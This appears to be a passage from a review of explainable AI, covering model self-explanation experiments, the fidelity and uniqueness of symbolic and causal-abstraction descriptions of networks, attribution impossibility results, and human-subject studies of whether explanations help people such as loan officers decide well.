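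In one experiment, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. The copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. In another, the copy received an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and had to predict what the original would produce if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The table shows how often different models got the whole prediction right when the original model was Qwen3-8B.

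| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half of them. Simply asking a model what influenced it is therefore a poor method, but training can greatly improve its reports.

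Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, since a copy of a model explains it better than a different model given the same training. A third experiment suggests that similar internals may be enough for this advantage. When models learned to describe what activates the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as the copy. A relative with 70 billion parameters did worse on most measures.

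A simpler possible explanation for the hint results is that the copy works out how it would answer without the hint and compares that with the suggested answer. Its prediction would then be correct and useful, but would come from imitating the original's behaviour instead of observing its computation. This explanation fits the activation results less well, because there the copy has to predict the effect of a change inside the network.

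Training changes the copy but not the original, so strictly speaking the copy doesn't explain itself. It also gets about one in six hint cases wrong, and its wording doesn't show which ones. Li and colleagues advise checking such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

A lender can check whether an applicant's default record changed a decision by deleting the record and running the model again, so an explanation from a model trained to describe itself adds little. Such explanations are more useful when there are too many questions to test one by one. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 131,000 internal features per layer. A copy of the model trained to describe these features and other activation patterns reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training data.

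## Whether symbolic descriptions match what the model does

Suppose a lender tells an auditor that its network follows the rule "(income AND no default) OR guarantor", and the auditor suspects that the network also uses postcodes. The auditor can test the rule by comparing its outputs with the network's, by logical proof, or by changing something inside the network. A description can pass one of these tests and fail another.

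### Outputs, proofs and interventions

The easiest test is to compare outputs. The auditor runs the rule and the network on the same applicants and counts how often they agree. One confirmed disagreement proves that the rule doesn't match the network exactly, but agreement doesn't prove that the two would also agree on applicants she hasn't tested. Even perfect agreement, which by Rudin's argument would make the network unnecessary, wouldn't show how the network reached its decisions.

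A proof covers every applicant the solver allows for, including those nobody thought to test. It could establish that changing the postcode never alters a decision, much as an abductive explanation does for one applicant. But the proof only concerns outputs, so a solver would accept "(income OR guarantor) AND (no default OR guarantor)" as readily as the lender's rule, which is equivalent but describes different steps. Solvers also can't yet handle networks the size of a modern language model.

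Interventions can test whether the network follows the steps in the rule. If it works out "adequate income and no default" before it uses the information about the guarantor, some part of it should hold that intermediate result, and changing that part should change decisions as the rule predicts. But researchers first have to find that part, can try only some of the possible changes, and may push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. The hint experiments on language models are also interventions, but on the input, so they show that a hint affected an answer but not how.

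### How an average conceals errors

Suppose an extracted rule agrees with the network on 9,500 of 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. Of the 500 disagreements, 300 concern the 600 applicants who recently moved to the country. Fidelity is then 50% for recent arrivals, the same as a coin toss would achieve, and about 98% for everyone else (9,200 of 9,400).

A small test could easily miss this. A random sample of 200 applicants would contain about ten disagreements, six of them among the dozen or so recent arrivals. Nobody would notice the pattern without sorting the results by length of residence. TREPAN's fidelity figures, which range from 86% to 96%, are averages of this kind. Johansson and colleagues propose separate estimates for each branch of a tree, but these help only if the tree tests length of residence.

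Fidelity can also be high because one decision is common. If the network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are what people ask about. Scoring conventions can similarly favour rules that make no positive predictions. Friedman and colleagues measured precision, the share of a rule's positive predictions that are correct, and gave a rule with none a perfect precision of 1. They also measured recall, the share of active cases that a rule finds, which is 0 for such rules.

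Fidelity also depends on the mix of applicants. If the share of recent arrivals grows from 6% to 30%, overall fidelity falls from 95% to about 84%, even if fidelity within each group stays the same.

It is harder to know whether the tree matches the network for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. Suppose the largest loan on file is 50,000 and the tree's last test on loan size is at 40,000. The tree treats a request for 500,000 like one for 45,000, while the network's score may keep falling as the loan grows. Fidelity on past applicants gives no information about such a request. Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter formula and the network it came from also gave different predictions for unusually dense clumps, and the formula's were more accurate.

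### Several descriptions of one decision

Two surrogates that each agree with the network on 95% of applicants can disagree with each other on up to 10% if they make their mistakes on different people. Even when both correctly predict a refusal, they may give different reasons for it. For example, if guarantors and favoured postcodes nearly always go together, a slightly different sample could change whether the algorithm's rule mentions guarantors or postcodes.

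Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their measures is the share of the *k* highest-scoring inputs that two methods have in common. They found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether an input counted for or against the output. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve such disagreements and used rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

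Two versions of the same method can also disagree. For the approved applicant with an adequate income, a clean record and no guarantor, counting an absent fact as a "no" gives Shapley values of 1/2 for income, 1/2 for the clean record and 0 for the guarantor. But when she was compared with the earlier population, in which 80% of applicants had a guarantor, the missing guarantor got the largest score. The top two inputs from each version have only one in common, an agreement of 50%.

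Both calculations are correct. The first compares her with someone who has no advantages, and the second with a typical applicant, so choosing a comparison resolves the disagreement. Some other disagreements arise because some methods approximate the model badly, and people can't tell which ones from the scores alone. People can also manipulate explanations so that they misrepresent a biased model.

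### An impossibility theorem for attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably answer a simple question: would a small change to this input raise or lower the output? The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for a comparison group.
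- The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The model belongs to a rich class, such as neural networks, in which behaviour near one case can vary almost independently of behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP's exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects of many small steps from a reference input to the actual one.

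Suppose income is a model's only input, its average output is 0.5, and its output for an applicant who earns 30,000 is 0.8. Completeness fixes the score for income at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two models can both match these numbers even if the output at 30,000 is still rising with income in one and falling after a peak at 28,000 in the other. Both models give a score of 0.3, so the applicant can't use the score to tell whether earning more would help her. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the function for income can change while the functions for the other inputs stay the same.

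The argument fails for simpler models. If the applicant knew that the output was a straight line, they could infer from a positive score and an above-average income that the line slopes upwards. But for a rich class of models, no test based on the scores alone can beat random guessing in the worst case.

The worst case may be rare, and the theorem doesn't establish how often scores mislead people about networks in actual use. It also doesn't apply to a proved rule such as "approve at any income from 25,000 to 35,000", which directly describes how the model behaves on nearby inputs. An unproved rule isn't guaranteed to describe that behaviour correctly. For a question about one input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

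### Smolensky's argument that symbols only approximate

Better methods might find more accurate rules, but the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that no symbolic description of a distributed system can be exactly right. His argument was mainly about models of human intuition. In such a network, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and exact laws hold only for the units. Rules about concepts are approximations, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

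A network's pattern for a concept can vary with context. A lender's network might represent an adequate income differently for employees and the self-employed, so that it adds 0.9 to an employee's sum and 0.6 to a self-employed person's. If a clean record adds 1.1 for both, the employee reaches 2.0 and passes the threshold of 1.8, but the self-employed applicant reaches only 1.7. A rule with one symbol for "adequate income" treats both applicants the same, so it is wrong about one of them. The lender could add a symbol for self-employment, but if the contribution of income depends on hundreds of circumstances, a complete set of rules would be as hard to follow as the network.

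Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the same year that thought must be symbolic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they thought the natural explanation was that thoughts have reusable parts, as sentences do. By their argument, a network with this ability would be running a symbolic program, and a description of that program would be exact at the symbolic level. But the argument is about what minds need, so it doesn't show that a lender's network contains such a program.

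Another reply is that approximations are often good enough, as Newtonian mechanics is for building bridges. Engineers know the conditions in which Newtonian mechanics fails, but a lender with only an average fidelity figure doesn't know for which applicants its rule misdescribes the model's decision.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that distributed representations have led many researchers to consider symbolic explanations of hidden units in neural networks futile. Their short rules were very accurate for most output layers but often poor for inner ones. This suggests that how well rules approximate a network varies between its parts, and that researchers have to measure it each time.

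### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a function for computing each variable from others. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and let ω match each change *i* to the network with a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

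τ(network run after change *i*) = algorithm run after change ω(*i*)

for every change that ω covers. The algorithm then predicts what the network does when someone interferes with it, as well as what it does normally.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm uses two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, *B*₂ is the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

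To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input (the base) but replace some of its activations with those from another input (the source).

| | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: first pair matches, second doesn't | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source: first pair doesn't match, second does | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base, with *B*₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | yes |

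Both inputs get a "no", but the mixture should get a "yes". The swap therefore can't succeed just by carrying over the source's answer.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate this. Two of its neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the objects in the first pair. If the two kinds of object are coded as 0 and 1, both neurons output 0 when the pair matches and one of them outputs 1 when it doesn't, so together they hold *B*₁. Copying their values from the source into the base changes the network's answer to yes. For a trained network, researchers repeat such swaps on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

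In a network trained on this task, researchers found the two variables as directions after rotating the coordinates of a layer, but they couldn't find separate groups of neurons for them. This fits another of Smolensky's ideas, that networks represent concepts as linear structures. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

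An algorithm can be useful without matching the network perfectly. For example, a network might follow the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. A longer algorithm that included this exception would match exactly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may explain more, because it lets people describe the exception as the network's mistake.

### When the mapping does the work

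The results of these tests depend on how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that no layer loses information about the input. For every layer, some setting of its activations must produce each possible output, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, the mapping can in effect recover the input from the activations and then set new activations that produce the answer the algorithm gives.

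Experiments showed that this happens in practice. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training.

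Two other results are more encouraging. The mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so it had partly memorised its examples. Linear mappings also tracked the models' real ability more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings where there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

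But linear mappings can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a lender's network stores a number *u*, which is 1 for a favoured postcode and −1 for any other, but never uses it. It also stores a score *s* and approves anyone whose score is above 0. Two applicants both have a score of 0.5, but only the first lives in a favoured postcode. A researcher's mapping swaps *u* + *s* between applicants and leaves *u* − *s* unchanged. The first applicant's *u* + *s* changes from 1.5 to the second's value of −0.5, while *u* − *s* stays at 0.5. This makes *u* = 0 and *s* = −0.5, so the network now refuses the first applicant. The researcher would wrongly conclude that postcodes affect the network's decisions.

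A "parasite feature" of this kind appeared in a study of how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The researchers hypothesized that the model tracks whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce such changes reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that this mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't add this way.

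### Many circuits for one behaviour

Many descriptions of a model can pass even strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This can be computed as "(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)", as "(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)", and in other ways. The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85 such circuits, which had on average about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each.

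They then worked in the other direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between two given causal models isn't unique.

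In these experiments, larger networks had more explanations. The last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working circuits. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show that it does.

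Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation here, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a description to pass several different kinds of test. They also think stricter requirements from causal abstraction could help. A description would have to account for all of the network's states, and researchers would have to show that the parts they left out make no difference.

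Alternatively, researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, even if it is not unique. This may be enough for an engineer who only wants to fix a fault. It is less satisfactory for an applicant who is told that the network rejected her because of her default record, if her postcode would explain the decision equally well.

### Evidence that could settle a dispute

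The lender and the auditor should test applicants for whom their descriptions predict different decisions. Other applicants can't help them choose between the descriptions, because both predict the same result. The auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If any pair gets different decisions, the lender's rule is incomplete, whatever its average fidelity. If no pair does, a proof could settle whether the postcode ever changes a small network's decision. For a larger network, she would need to test many pairs, including people from small groups and people unlike those on file. She would also have to vary inputs from which the network could infer an address, such as the applicant's bank branch.

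Settling a dispute about the network's steps also requires interventions. Suppose the lender claims that a direction in the activations represents a clean record. It should choose the direction using one set of applicants and test it on others with new combinations of facts. Swapping values along that direction should change the decisions that depend on a clean record and leave the rest alone. Sovrano and colleagues measure this selectivity as the difference between how often an intervention changes decisions where a rule applies and how often it changes them where the rule doesn't. If those rates are 60% and 55%, the difference is only five percentage points, and the rule is of little use for predicting when that part of the network affects decisions.

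Deleting the direction should also make the network worse at decisions that depend on a clean record. The carry in Llama's addition failed this test. As a control, the lender should run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network has learned. The same tests should be applied to the auditor's description.

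Sometimes both descriptions will pass. If both predict that the network will approve the applicant once the lender corrects her faulty default record, she may not need to know which is right. The lender can check that prediction by running the network again with the corrected record.

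## Whether explanations help people understand and decide

A rule can match the lender's model exactly and still be useless to the refused applicant if she can't work out from it why she didn't get the loan. Only experiments with people can show whether she can, and researchers seldom run them. Stan and colleagues found few in symbolic explainable AI, and they are also scarce in the wider field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes an attempt to count the explainable AI papers that evaluate their methods on people, which earlier researchers had done only on a small scale. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that the few studies with people usually look at a single method or use, so they have limited implications for the rest of the field.

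People who can use a rule correctly may still make poor decisions with it, so it matters which of the two an experiment measured.

### Reading rules and tables

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes a set of rules slow to use. Their rules described the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants read a few facts about an alien and the rules that a computer supposedly followed. They then predicted the computer's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

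The table shows how much each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
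| Writing concepts out in place instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

New concepts had statistically significant effects for both subjects, but length did for only one. Repetition had no significant effect for either.

The last row is surprising because defining a term can shorten a rule. A lender could define "creditworthy" as "adequate income and no past default" and then write "approve if creditworthy or if there is a guarantor", but the results suggest that most people would be quicker with the full condition written out. Lage and colleagues think separate definitions may make rules harder to scan. They also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes saved time, so defining a term may still be worthwhile if its name is already familiar to readers.

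None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. The kind of question mattered more. People were slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of changing a fact than when they had to predict a recommendation. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer. The refused applicant faces the harder kind of question when she asks whether she would have got the loan without the default, so a lender that gives her the rule should also tell her the answer.

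The format of a description also matters. A decision table lists combinations of facts with the outcome for each, like the table of the loan unit's eight cases. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared such tables with trees and rules. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them in a credit-scoring task. But full tables quickly become long, and in a 1992 study of games people preferred trees.

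In another experiment that Lage and colleagues cite, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from separate rules than from an ordered list. Each rule in an ordered list applies only if no earlier rule does, so the reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. CORELS, the algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists, produces ordered lists.

Two formulas with the same meaning may also differ in how easy they are to read. Software often rewrites logical formulas into equivalent forms that are quicker to compute with, but people may find other forms clearer. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare the standard forms from a reader's point of view, using explanations that software agents gave for their actions in highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks.

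### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Supporters of readable models expect people who can see how a model works to know when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its output, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The two-input version started from a constant and added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

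In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of a two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who used an eight-input model with its workings hidden, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

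The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to notice this, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

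Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons. The weights might distract people from the apartment itself. Or people who understood the model well might write down its inflated price as their guess and then stay close to that number, an effect known as anchoring.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated all the prices without a model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, 800 people did not guess the model's prediction, and the disadvantage returned, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage disappeared again when a message warned people that the combination of rooms was unusual, which fits the idea that the weights had distracted them.

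The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If *u*₁ is someone's first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave predictions did not differ significantly between the readable two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. Presenting the opaque model's predictions as those of a human expert made no significant difference either.

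The participants were laypeople using one linear model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that experts, rule lists or other tasks might give different results. But few models are simpler than a sum of two terms. If people miss an obvious error in such a model, a lender shouldn't assume that its staff will find errors in a longer one just because they can read it. The experiments suggest two easy precautions. Loan officers could record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction, and software could warn them about unusual applications.

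### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In an invented example, a loan officer makes 100 yes/no decisions with help from a model that is right in 80 of them. Each cell gives the number of cases without explanations, then the number with them.

| | Model is right (80 cases) | Model is wrong (20 cases) |
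|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the model | 68 → 74 (appropriate) | 8 → 14 (over-reliance) |
| Officer overrules the model | 12 → 6 (under-reliance) | 12 → 6 (appropriate) |

The officer makes 80 correct decisions both without explanations (68 + 12) and with them (74 + 6). With explanations, she follows the model in 88 cases instead of 76, so a survey would probably show that she trusts it more, but her decisions are no better on average. An applicant whose file contains a mistake is worse off, because the officer is less likely to overrule the model when it is wrong.

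If *a* is the model's accuracy, *q* the share of correct advice the officer follows and *r* the share of wrong advice she follows, her own accuracy is

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

In the example, explanations raise *q* from 85% to 92.5% and *r* from 40% to 70%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise her accuracy from about 84% to 89%. An experimenter might conclude that explanations help, even though they only made her more compliant and the model alone would still be more accurate.

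In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions on subjects including medical risk and loan defaults. In every case they reviewed, the model alone outperformed the person and model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%.

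For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some of that group also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument.

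The model's help was useful, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the recommendation were right 88% of the time.

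The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes there, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned from these mistakes to rely on it less.

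People also valued explanations that did not improve their results. A researcher prepared one kind by hand, adding the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. Depending on the task, 63% to 70% of people who saw these explanations found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% to 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations made people less inclined to accept uncertain recommendations, but anyone who doubted a recommendation still had to work out the right answer, and decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

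Bansal and colleagues' experiments are a better test of persuasive text than of symbolic descriptions. None of the explanations were rules, and those for the logic questions didn't come from the model. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each possible answer, drawing partly on a test-preparation book, so a wrong recommendation came with an argument in the same style as a right one. A language model's fluent justification of a refusal could mislead a loan officer in the same way. A faithful rule that mentions a default the officer knows to be a mistake would at least give her a reason to overrule the model, though these experiments can't show whether she would.

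A 2015 study of clinical software by Bussone and colleagues, cited by Lage and colleagues, found a similar trade-off. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### What DARPA concluded from 12,700 participants

The teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme tested their systems on about 12,700 people. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest took part unsupervised, many online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's manager, lists the main findings. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need them, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen performance.

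Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This conflicts with most of Bansal and colleagues' results and with the experiment on apartments. Turek's slides give no effect sizes and cite a 2019 report on the programme's first phase, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence despite having fewer participants. Both findings could be correct if the studies used different kinds of explanation. An explanation that reveals a mistake, for example by showing that an image classifier relied on the background, may help people reject the output, while one that gives reasons to accept the output may not.

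In a study with radiologists, researchers explained an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung on x-rays by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at identifying the condition. Being able to predict the output is useful for testing the algorithm, but the study doesn't show that the explanations would improve care.

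Another team, at the University of California, Berkeley, let people advise a self-driving system with written rules. Turek reports that this increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The advice also made the system safer, which is better evidence of a benefit than increased trust.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every user and that researchers still need well-established measures of whether an explanation works. DARPA originally planned to compare the teams' systems on common problems, but decided that it would learn more from a wider range of subjects, which made the results harder to compare. One team tried to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational model, but this proved too ambitious, so the team produced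 descriptive models instead.

### Finding faults in a model

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments test the wrong use. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, whereas an auditor may spend days looking for faults in one model. In the apartment study, the model's weights distracted participants who were pricing one apartment at a time but helped the researchers find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to invent apartments that it would misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

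Turek also describes research at Carnegie Mellon University on "poisoned" classifiers. These are models whose training someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch in an image, makes them give wrong answers. The researchers built an explanation tool that generates images of what the trigger might look like, which a person can then test on the model. As of September 2020, a person using this tool detected poisoned classifiers better than automated systems did on their own.

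The most detailed evidence on finding faults comes from several years of experiments at Oregon State University with agents that play strategy games, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions. Some saw no explanations, while others saw a map of what the agent focused on, a chart of the rewards it expected, or both. Only those who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw no explanations. In every group, accuracy in predicting the agent's next move varied greatly between decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

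The researchers then built an agent that plans ahead by searching a tree of possible moves and the situations it expects them to lead to. The tree is a faithful explanation because it contains the whole search behind a decision, but it is too large to show all at once. Eleven students explored parts of the tree, and eleven others used the same display for an agent that doesn't look ahead.

Dodge and colleagues counted how often the students used the explanations to comment on the agent's reasoning. The students with the tree made 48 such comments and the others made 20. Nine of the 48 reported a flaw in the reasoning or a confusing explanation, compared with four of the 20. The difference is promising, but the numbers are too small to confirm it.

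Many participants seemed unsure how to go about using the explanations, so the researchers adapted a review procedure that the US Army developed in the 1970s. For each stretch of a game, it works roughly as follows:

1. Say what you think should happen next.
2. Watch, then describe what actually happened and why.
3. Look at the explanation and say why the agent acted as it did.
4. Say what you would change about its decisions.

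People who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but not the procedure. They also found more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, and more of their reports were correct. The participants knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Because both groups saw explanations, the experiment shows that the procedure helps people use them, but it did not test whether having explanations is better than having none.

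Researchers can also underestimate an explanation by choosing a poor measure. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that traditional ways of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behaviour can give misleading results. In a study with 69 participants, they instead used a measure called "loss in value" to find which people their explanations served well and when.

### Contesting a decision

None of these experiments put people in the position of the refused applicant, who has a decision against her and a chance to appeal. She has an advantage over the participants because she knows facts about herself that may be wrong in the model's data. If the lender tells her that a past default led to the refusal, and she never defaulted, she can recognise the error without judging the whole model or predicting its other decisions.

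An experiment on appeals could give people refusals based on files about themselves, with a mistake planted in some of the files. One group would receive the exact rule, another a counterfactual, another a list of scores and another no explanation. Researchers would need to count how many people find a mistake that affected the decision and how many appeal when there is no such mistake. With only the first count, an explanation that encouraged everyone to appeal would do well. Similarly, an explanation that encourages people to follow the model's advice looks good when the model is usually right.
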